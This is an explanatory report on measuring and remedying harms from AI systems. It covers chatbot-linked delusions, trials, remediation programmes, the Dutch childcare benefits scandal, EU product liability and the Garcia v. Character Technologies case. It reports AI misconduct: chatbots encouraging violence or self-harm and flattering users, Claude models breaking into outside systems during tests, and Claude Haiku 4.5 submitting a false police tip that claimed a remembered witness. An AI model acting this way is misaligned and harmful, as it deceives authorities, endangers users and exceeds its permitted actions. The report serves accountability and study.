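The 55.1% also depends on raters recognising a delusion in a short written account. They gave the same rating in 70.8% of cases, so they disagreed on about 54 of the 185. Some of the agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

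κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each rating. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For delusions it was 0.52, which implies that pₑ was about 0.39:

κ = (0.708 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.52

The raters' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. Morrin and colleagues call this moderate, and suggest that the accounts often gave no indication of how firmly people held their beliefs. The third rater's decisions on the disputed cases could have noticeably changed the 55.1% figure.

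Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. On whether an account described harm to others, they agreed 93.5% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.27. An invented example with 200 accounts and a simple yes or no shows how this happens:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 3 | 7 |
| Rater A: no | 7 | 183 |

1. The raters agree on 3 + 183 = 186 accounts, so pₒ is 0.93.
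2. Each says yes to 5% and no to 95%. By chance they would both say yes in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases and both say no in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so pₑ is 0.905.
3. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.26.

Nearly all the agreement comes from accounts in which neither rater saw harm. At least one rater saw harm in 17 accounts, and both did in three of them. In the real study, the formula implies chance agreement of about 91%, and the final count included only five accounts describing harm to others. For rare harms, auditors should therefore publish kappa and the number of positive cases alongside the percentage agreement.

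The raters also agreed only weakly on whether an account described the first appearance of a new mental illness, a judgement that is important for establishing cause. They marked 44.9% of the accounts this way, but kappa was 0.35, so the percentage is too unreliable to support the argument that chatbots make healthy people ill.

Kappa for death by suicide was 1.00, meaning that the raters always read the accounts the same way. They could also agree on a mistaken account, so a high kappa does not show that the accounts are true.

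### Reading the conversations themselves

Chat logs are better evidence of what a chatbot wrote than anyone's memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, were psychologically harmed by using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some participants were recruited through the Human Line Project, so the sample may overlap with the 185 accounts.

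The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot presenting itself as sentient. Because there were too many messages to code by hand, they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score each message for each code. They then checked 560 of these judgements themselves. The model's judgements matched the human majority 77.9% of the time (kappa 0.566). Agreement among the humans was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

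These averages hide large differences between codes. Kappa between the model and humans was only 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. For the most sensitive codes, the researchers read every message the model had flagged, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. An auditor who relied on the model's flags would have overstated the number of messages expressing violent thoughts by more than half.

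In the final coding, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages presented the chatbot as sentient. All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When they disclosed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in 33.3% of cases. The paper also gives 17% for encouraging or facilitating violence, possibly because of a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged it.

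The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages showing signs of sycophancy, more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. The category includes simply summarising what the user had said, which alone accounted for 36.3% of chatbot messages. Without logs from people who came to no harm, we can't know whether these chatbots flattered their users unusually often. The researchers also excluded logs without delusions, so the presence of delusions in every remaining log is not a finding.

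After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be the ones who declare their love. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and that they mostly lacked diagnoses or health outcomes. The logs do show that the chatbots wrote some of the things people had reported, including encouragement of violence. Once other evidence has shown that an injury occurred, the logs give an audit valuable evidence about the system's part in it.

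### What medical records can add

Medical records have a different weakness, since they contain diagnoses but few details of what the chatbot wrote. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the researchers looked for words like "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings, and found them in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 cases.

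Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, which is probably too low an estimate of the share of psychiatric patients harmed by chatbots, because many of the 54,000 may never have used one and others may not have mentioned it to a doctor. Dividing 38 by 126 gives 30%, which is probably too high, because staff have more reason to write about a chatbot when it seems to be part of the problem. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms. The number of worrying notes rose over time, but the researchers attribute part of the increase to greater awareness among staff.

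Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, want clinicians to ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs. Useful questions include how long and how late at night the patient uses one, whether its replies have influenced important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops. The paper avoids the popular term "AI psychosis", which isn't a recognised diagnosis and assumes a cause that nobody has proved. Clinicians usually attribute a psychotic episode to several factors. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was not the primary cause but contributed to the patient's deterioration. An audit can count that as an injury if the patient would have been less ill without the chatbot.

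### What trials have found

Randomised trials avoid the problem of prior illness. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal computations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the four weeks.

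The warmer versions had no detectable effect on mental health compared with the colder ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm, though they did not randomly assign people to the single-conversation group.

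They did find signs of dependence. About 23% of participants grew sadder about ending their conversations while liking the chatbot less. The researchers express the effect of the warmer versions as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number needed to harm was 23 for the warmer versions, equivalent to a rise of about 4 percentage points, and 11 for warm versions combined with personal conversations, or about 9 points. "Harm" is a strong word here, since the researchers counted a pattern of ratings that may or may not lead to illness.

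The null result on mental health is good evidence against a sizeable average effect over four weeks, but very little evidence against rare injuries. If the two warmer versions of the chatbot had made one user in 1,000 worse by three standard deviations, a catastrophic change for that person, the average among their users would have moved by only 0.003 standard deviations. If the five versions were equally common, about 800 participants used a warmer version, and perhaps one would have been harmed in this way.

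*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot daily for three weeks with people who played word games, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app for students, found that loneliness fell slightly more among those who used the app, and that their sense of belonging was slightly stronger. Loneliness also fell in the control group as the semester went on, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have greatly overstated the app's benefit. Moore and colleagues also cite a trial in which a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list, though using such a chatbot is very different from talking to a general one all night.

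Some effects may take longer to matter. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) reports a study in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3%, while their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. This may be the same study as the 28-day randomised trial of 981 people in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). A changed preference is not an injury, but it could lead to one if people drift away from friends who would have noticed something was wrong.

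*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people interacted less with other humans. The questions about companionship changed between the two surveys, which makes the answers harder to compare. The study was also observational, so people whose lives were already getting worse may have been more likely to keep their AI companions.

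There is even less evidence on psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, of which only seven focused on psychosis or delusions.

### A study that could separate injury from prior illness

A harmless chatbot can look dangerous if people with a previous illness are more likely to use it heavily. In an invented example, such people are four times as common among heavy users as among other users. Their risk of getting worse over a year is 20%, compared with 2% for people without a previous illness, however much either group uses the chatbot.

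| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Previously ill | 400 | 100 |
| Previously ill who get worse | 80 | 20 |
| Not previously ill | 600 | 900 |
| Not previously ill who get worse | 12 | 18 |
| Total who get worse | 92 of 1,000 | 38 of 1,000 |

Heavy users get worse 2.4 times as often, although the chatbot has harmed nobody. Comparing heavy users with other users who have the same history of illness removes the difference. If the chatbot instead raised the risk for previously ill heavy users to 30%, the same comparison would reveal 40 extra cases. The chatbot would have injured those 40 people, even though all of them had been ill before.

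To make this comparison with real people, researchers have to assess them before anything goes wrong. A suitable study could run as follows:

1. Recruit people from clinics and the general population without asking whether a chatbot has harmed them. Record their psychiatric history, symptoms, sleep, loneliness, drug use and chatbot use at the start.
2. Repeat short questionnaires every two weeks for at least a year, and collect chat logs from those who agree. If heavy use regularly comes before the symptoms, the chatbot is a more plausible cause. If sleeplessness and suspicion come first, the illness may be driving the use.
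3. Have clinicians who don't know how much anyone uses a chatbot make the diagnoses. Link the results to records of hospital admissions, sick leave and deaths, so that people who stop answering don't simply disappear.
4. Compare people with similar histories and symptoms at the start, and report new illness separately from the worsening of an old one.

The study would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which is a serious obstacle. It would need far fewer if it recruited people who already have early symptoms. In one clinical model that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues use, 11% of people with moderate early symptoms go on to develop psychosis. Detecting a rise from 11% to 16% would take about 730 people in each group, though the result might not apply to people without such symptoms.

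Even careful matching can miss factors such as a recent bereavement that nobody recorded. Randomisation would deal with this, but no ethics committee should let researchers assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that flatters delusions. Researchers could instead randomly assign restrictions on access. The case report on manic psychosis suggests exploring care plans that restrict chatbot use during acute illness. A trial could give all participating patients who use chatbots the usual treatment, offer half of them such a plan as well, and stop early if either group did clearly worse. If patients with the plan recovered faster or relapsed less often, the difference would estimate the injury that unrestricted access had been causing.

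## Stopping the harm and repairing the damage

Remediation is everything an organisation does, after finding a harm, to stop it and repair the damage. If an audit shows that a fraud detector wrongly stops 3% of payments, the organisation still has to restart the affected families' payments, pay them what they missed and fix the detector before it harms more families.

### Four responses to a wrongful denial

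*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm. Suppose a welfare agency's detector wrongly stops a mother's housing benefit of $900 a month for four months. She pays $150 in interest on money she borrows for rent, and $100 in late fees.

| Response | Meaning | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Halting the harm | Restarts the payments in the fifth month |
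| Repair | Correcting the harm, to return the person to her earlier position | Pays $3,600 in arrears and deletes the fraud flag |
| Reparation | Compensating for the harm | Pays the $250, and something for the distress |
| Prevention | Acting before the harm occurs | Telephones claimants before it stops a payment |

If the agency only restarts the payments, the mother is still $3,850 worse off. If it also pays the arrears, she is still $250 worse off and has had four months of worry. Improving the detector does not compensate her, but if the agency promptly repays every victim without improving the detector, it will keep harming people.

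Machine learning researchers usually use "recourse" more narrowly, to mean the steps a person can take to reverse a decision, such as paying off a credit card to qualify for a loan. That meaning fits a wrongful denial badly, because nothing about the mother needed to change.

Hopkins and colleagues leave acknowledgement out of the four responses because they regard it as a condition for all of them. They also say that a response must be technically and legally achievable, and that the parties must agree to it or someone must compel them.

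### Obstacles in the supply chain

A welfare agency that built its own detector can do all four things itself, but many deployers can't because one firm's model is built into another firm's product.

Hopkins and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented hospital. One company supplies the electronic patient records, a second supplies software that turns doctors' speech into notes in those records, and a third supplies a model that reads the records and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that works better overall but mishears a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. As a result, the sepsis model underestimates some patients' risk, and doctors respond too late. The sepsis company starts losing customers and may not know that the speech company exists.

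The hospital can switch to another sepsis model, but this won't stop the harm if the new one uses the same faulty notes. If the speech software and the sepsis model are sold together, the hospital may have to give up both. Repairing the damage is harder because somebody must first trace the fault to the speech software. By then, the wrong notes are in patients' records and perhaps in the training data for the next model. A patient seeking compensation has to show which company was responsible, and each can plausibly blame another. To prevent the harm, the companies would have to test updates together or at least announce them. The only preventive step the hospital can take alone is to rely less on the sepsis model.

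Market structure affects which of these obstacles matters most. If one firm owns the whole chain, it can find the fault by comparing versions, but it has little reason to admit it, and the hospital may lose its entire records system if it leaves. If many small firms compete, the hospital can credibly threaten to leave, but perhaps nobody can see where the fault began. Hopkins and colleagues reasoned from this hypothetical case and did no interviews, so they can't say how often any of this happens.

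A deployer probably has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can insist on notice of every update, the right to return to an earlier version, and a record of which version produced each decision. Without that record, a hospital that learns in June of a faulty update can't tell which patients the update affected in March.

### How often anyone puts things right

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied what followed 1,060 incidents, all the complete entries that the volunteer-edited AIAAIC repository received before December 2024. They read every summary and found 671 incidents with a tangible response, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. They drew up a list of ten kinds of action from a random 200 of these. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to search the summaries and linked news articles of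 all 1,060 incidents for each kind.

| Action | Incidents | Share | Who took it most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 114 | 11% | Regulators and governments (101) |
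| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public (70) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and governments (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

Companies issued statements in about nine times as many incidents as they paid compensation. Many of those statements were denials or justifications.

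Xiao and colleagues report a "remedy" in 15% of incidents (about 159), but this category combines compensation with penalties such as fines, which go to the state, not the victim. Only 65 incidents involved compensation, so roughly 94 of the "remedied" incidents, or 59%, had a penalty and no recorded payment to anyone harmed.

The people harmed took part mainly by suing. Affected users sued in 84 incidents and affected non-users in 27, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. These counts conflict with the paper's discussion, which says that regulators and advocacy groups brought lawsuits more often than those directly affected. The people harmed had almost no recorded part in deciding on payments, redesigns or new policies.

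These figures rely on news reports, which could bias them in either direction. A company will appear to have paid nothing if it quietly refunded its customers, settled on condition of secrecy, or lost a lawsuit after the last article on file was published. But companies are probably more likely to respond to a harm that reaches the news than to one that doesn't, so the share of all AI harms that lead to compensation may be well below 6%. The repository also includes controversies in which it's hard to say who should have been paid.

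The language model is another source of error. The researchers compared its answers with human coding on 20 incidents for each kind of action, and it was right on 17 for discontinuation and 16 for compensation. The paper doesn't report how many of the four mistakes on compensation were payments the model overlooked and how many were false alarms. If the model missed four of every ten real payments, the true total would be about 108 incidents, or 10%. If four of every ten payments it reported were false alarms, the total would be about 39, or under 4%. Compensation is uncommon in this collection either way, but the 6% is a rough figure.

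### The steps of a remediation programme

Remediation usually begins with suspending all or part of the system. If a fraud detector also approves honest claimants for payment, turning it off completely could delay thousands of benefit payments, so the agency should stop it from blocking payments but let it continue approving them. Before changing anything, the agency should save the logs and the current version of the model, because the later steps depend on them. The harm can continue after suspension if the clerks who take over apply the same bad rule, or if other departments keep acting on flags they have already received.

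The agency then has to find everyone affected, and a first search can easily miss people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. The company had searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. In August 2026, while gathering records for the evaluation group METR, it discovered a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

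Checking that the search finds the four known cases is useful, but four is a small number. A search that finds only 70% of cases would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A welfare agency can run a stronger check using its successful appeals. If it knows of 200 wrongful stoppages from appeals and its search of the logs finds 180 of them, the search probably finds about 90% of cases like those. It may miss a larger share of the cases that nobody appealed.

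The agency should then notify the people found. Letters are cheap, but they go to the last known address, so they may not reach a family that lost its home because of the stoppage. The agency may therefore reach 80% of all victims but far fewer of those it harmed most, so it should report the two figures separately. It should write in a language the recipient reads, explain what went wrong and what it will do, and make sure the letter doesn't look like a scam.

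When the agency reconsiders the cases, the main danger is that the same staff will apply the same rule to the same data and confirm the first decision. New reviewers should work without seeing the detector's score. The agency should also have to show that a stoppage was right, because a claimant asked to prove her income from six years ago may no longer have the payslips.

Restoring what people lost means correcting records as well as returning money. A cancelled debt may remain in a credit file, and a fraud flag may remain in another department's database. Some losses, such as a job or tenancy that has gone to someone else, can't be restored and can only be compensated.

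Operators often correct only the error that the audit described. If the auditors reported that the detector used an outdated rent figure, the agency may update the rent and leave an outdated childcare allowance in place. A follow-up audit should therefore use new cases, and enough of them to show that the error rate is low. If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 300 stoppages without an error to show that the rate is below 1%.

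Each step needs its own measure of success:

| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| Suspend the system | Days from the finding to the last wrongful stoppage |
| Find everyone affected | Share of independently known cases that the search finds |
| Notify them | Share who confirm that they got the message, and days from discovery to notice |
| Decide their cases again | Agreement with outside reviewers on a random sample |
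| Restore what was lost | Share with both money and records put right, and days to payment |
| Compensate | Payment as a share of each person's assessed loss, and days to payment |
| Correct the system | Error rate on the old cases and on new ones |
| Audit again | Harm rate in use, with its upper bound |

The median number of days to payment is misleading if it covers only the people who have been paid. An agency that has paid 40 of 100 victims in a median of 20 days can truthfully report 20 days while the other 60 are still waiting. It should include the unpaid victims too, which means it can't know the median until half of all victims have been paid.

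Some people miss out on repayment at each step of the process. Suppose 1,000 people wrongly lost a benefit. The agency finds 90% of them, its letters reach 80% of those, and 75% of the people it reaches return a form. Reviewers then decide 90% of these cases correctly, and 95% of the resulting payments arrive. Only about 462 people get their money. If the agency reopened every case it found and paid without waiting for a form, about 770 people would get their money, assuming the same rates at the other steps. A benefits agency often has the bank details it would need. Australia's second Robodebt settlement required people to register, and most of those with unlawful debts did not.

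### A false tip in Philadelphia

Discovering a harm late can do more damage than sending letters slowly. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) adds that the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

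Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, nine days after that. The police called the delay unacceptable. Telling them on the day of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only nine days, so checking the model's actions sooner could have shortened it much more.

The police system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, so this appears to have been a near miss. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent up to 81 days looking for a witness who did not exist. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, so only the organisation responsible for the error could start the remediation.

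Anthropic took several of these steps. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, and Fortune says that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Police officials also met the company's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other cases and judges that they had "minimal real-world impact". It does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are fair, but without the names, outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own assessment. In Philadelphia, however, the police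 could check their tip records and confirm that the tip had gone no further.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has had to repair damage on a far larger scale. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, officials used a risk-scoring model to help choose which parents to check, and it gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Many of the parents had low incomes or a migrant background. Families lost homes and jobs, and some had children taken into care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

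The model was only part of the cause. Officials' actions and a harsh reading of the law left parents with ruinous debts after a check. The compensation scheme sensibly covers parents whom the authority treated with bias or undue harshness, without requiring them to prove that the model selected them.

In December 2020 the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. A new recovery agency quickly checked whether each parent qualified, then assessed their file in full. Parents could apply until the end of 2023, and about 69,500 did. By the end of 2025 the agency had finished nearly all the full assessments, except those of some parents it had trouble reaching.

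By then the government had paid out just over €1.7 billion under the flat payment and the full assessments. The average after a full assessment was about €40,400, which implies some 42,000 recognised victims, or six in ten applicants. About 60% of them received exactly the €30,000 minimum. The other 40% must therefore have averaged about €56,000:

(40,400 − 0.6 × 30,000) ÷ 0.4 = 56,000

The government also suspended the collection of applicants' public debts and cancelled about €1 billion of recognised victims' debts, but only those dating from before 31 December 2020. The suspension covered about 100,000 people, and around half of the applicants who benefited turned out not to be victims. Since April 2024 the authorities have resumed collection once a person's assessment is over. The government has conceded that parents may have lost track of what they owed. Pausing debt collection helps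 for a few months, but after several years it can leave a family with many old bills to pay.

Parents who lost more than the full assessment awarded can claim further damages, and this part of the compensation remains unfinished. SGH, a foundation that runs one route for these claims, says its method has cost more than planned, partly because the ministry wants many documents proving the damage. SGH has an interest in blaming the ministry, though it also expected costs to fall in 2026. In March 2026 the government was still answering the foundation's call for "five choices" on a fair recovery (Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, 2026). In July a district court imposed penalty payments in connection with the recovery operation. The government has aimed to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027, seven years after it promised the €30,000.

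### Flat payments or individual assessment

A flat payment is quick and spares people from proving each loss, but it gives too much to some and too little to others. An individual assessment can match the loss, but it takes time, staff and paperwork. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 victims, 600 lost €10,000 each and 400 lost €50,000 each, a total of €26 million. Each assessment costs €5,000 and the agency can complete 40 a month, so assessing everyone would cost €5 million and take 25 months.

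| Scheme | Compensation | Assessments | Total cost | People paid less than they lost | Months to finish assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 for everyone | €30m | None | €30m | 400 | 0 |
| Individual assessment for everyone | €26m | €5m | €31m | 0 | 25 |
| €10,000 for everyone, then assessment on request | €26m | €2m | €28m | 0 | 10 |
| €30,000 for everyone, then assessment on request | €38m | €2m | €40m | 0 | 10 |

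The flat payment costs almost as much as assessing everyone and still leaves the 400 worst-hit people €20,000 short. A smaller flat payment followed by assessment on request is the best option here, but only if the 600 people with small losses don't ask for an assessment. If they all do, the third scheme costs as much and takes as long as the second. The fourth costs €12 million more than the third, but gives people with small losses less reason to ask.

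The Dutch scheme resembles the fourth, except that the agency carried out full assessments for nearly everyone. For about 60% of recognised victims, the assessment did not raise the payment above the minimum. Some of these assessments still established that a parent was a victim, and others may have given parents an explanation they wanted. But the work occupied staff while parents with larger losses waited.

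Deciding who qualifies can also delay a flat payment. Each payment was €30,000, so the agency had good reason to check every application, and about four in ten applicants did not qualify. The tax authority might have saved time by using its own files to identify the parents it had accused, if those files were good enough.

Agencies can also set standard amounts for particular losses, for example €8,000 for an eviction and €1,500 for each year of wrongful debt collection. A claimant then has to prove that she was evicted, but not what the eviction cost her, and a single letter may be enough proof. The standard amount will still be too high or too low for many people, but usually by less than if everyone received the same sum. People with unusually large losses would still need a full assessment, and the agency could start those assessments first.

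## Compensation and orders from courts and regulators

The Dutch government promised to pay the parents, but when an organisation denies owing anything, the people it harmed usually need a court or regulator to make it pay.

### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it. In a product liability claim, she must prove instead that the product was defective, and it often doesn't matter how careful the manufacturer was. Either way, she must also prove that she suffered a kind of damage the law recognises, and that the breach or defect caused it.

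American and British civil courts generally ask whether causation is more likely than not, a chance above 50%. When the main evidence is a harm rate, this standard can deny compensation to people who were injured or award it to people who weren't. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people with early symptoms of an illness get much worse within a year without a chatbot, 15 in 1,000 do with one, and the chatbot prevents no cases. The chance that the chatbot caused any one of the 15 cases is 5 ÷ 15, or about 33%. On the rates alone, all 15 people would lose, including the five it injured. If 25 in 1,000 got much worse with the chatbot, the chance would be 15 ÷ 25, or 60%, and all 25 could win, including the ten who would have got much worse anyway.

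If rates of harm are the only evidence, a claimant can win only if the system more than doubled the risk. Otherwise, she needs evidence about her own case, such as a chat log showing that the chatbot introduced the delusion that later put her in hospital.

The defendant usually holds the best evidence. A benefit claimant may have one letter, while the agency has the score, the model version that produced it, the test results, and perhaps an email complaining about the fault. In American courts, discovery lets each side demand documents and sworn testimony before trial. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth used it to obtain an order for documents about its nH Predict software. But a claimant usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before she gets much, so she must write a plausible complaint without the documents that would prove it. An outside audit can help her most at this point, even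 if its evidence is too weak to win the case.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

European claimants have generally had weaker rights to obtain the other side's documents. The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, should narrow the gap. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, extends to software and AI, and allows compensation for psychological harm.

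Users can claim for psychological damage only if it is medically recognised. A user could claim for developing a diagnosed psychosis, but probably not for feeling miserable for a month. Software counts as a product even when a company supplies it over the internet, and a court judging whether it was defective can consider how it kept learning after release.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes the accompanying presumptions as rebuttable, meaning the defendant can still disprove them.

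| What the claimant establishes | What the court then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant withheld evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
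| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to double the dose of his heart medicine, and he falls seriously ill. He could use his chat log and hospital records to support a request for the company's safety tests. If a court ordered the company to disclose the tests and it refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective, but the man would still have to show that the defect caused his illness.

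The company might argue that its chatbot only supplied information. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide whether a reply generated for one user is more like the content of an e-book or the output of a medical device.

Many of the harms in this report fall outside the directive because purely financial loss and discrimination don't by themselves give rise to a claim. If a fraud detector wrongly stopped a mother's housing benefit, she could not use the directive to recover the money and would need administrative law or another kind of claim. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

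The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the old rules, and lawyers will probably argue about whether a major update turns an existing chatbot into a new product.

Many countries also looked likely to be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that about a third of the 27 member states had published draft bills. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also found uneven progress. If a country misses the deadline, claimants generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

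Some lawyers oppose liability without fault for AI. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that it compensates visible harm while discouraging systems whose larger benefits go unseen. Courts do hear from the people a system injured and not from those it helped. But a claimant under the directive must still establish a defect, if only through a presumption, so a company isn't liable merely because someone was hurt. A large net benefit is also a poor reason to deny an injured person compensation when the company could have removed the defect at little cost.

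### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). According to the complaint, Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, became addicted to it, grew attached to a chatbot imitating a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024 moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot.

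The complaint also alleges that his therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media for his problems. If the complaint is right, an auditor who relied on the therapist's notes would have recorded the wrong cause.

Character Technologies, its two founders and Google asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On 21 May 2025 the judge allowed nearly all of the case to proceed.

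| Issue | Ruling in May 2025 | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, where a claim concerns defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it | Whether it was defective |
| Are the chatbot's words protected speech? | The judge was not prepared to say so "at this stage" | The whole question |
| Did the company owe users a duty? | Yes, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk | Whether it failed in that duty and caused the death |
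| Is Google liable for supplying a component? | The allegations were sufficient | Whether its technology was in the app and was defective |
| Is Google liable for aiding the company? | The allegations were sufficient | Whether it actually knew of a defect |
| Can a Florida court try the founders? | Their objection failed for the time being | They could object again after more evidence |

The only claim the judge dismissed was for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports.

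In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticized the ruling. He thought an app's defects could not be separated from its content, because nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. The judge treated the lack of age checks as a possible design defect, but Goldman argued that the US Constitution barred the government from requiring such checks, so their absence could not make an app defective. He also warned that any company that lets others build on its model could become liable for whatever they build.

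The first objection has some merit. A chatbot that declares its love to a 14-year-old is producing words, but someone also designed it to behave like a person. Still, some features are easy to separate from content, such as a way for users to report disturbing replies. As long as courts distinguish design from content, an audit that documents an app's design, with dates and versions, will probably be more useful to a claimant than a collection of shocking replies.

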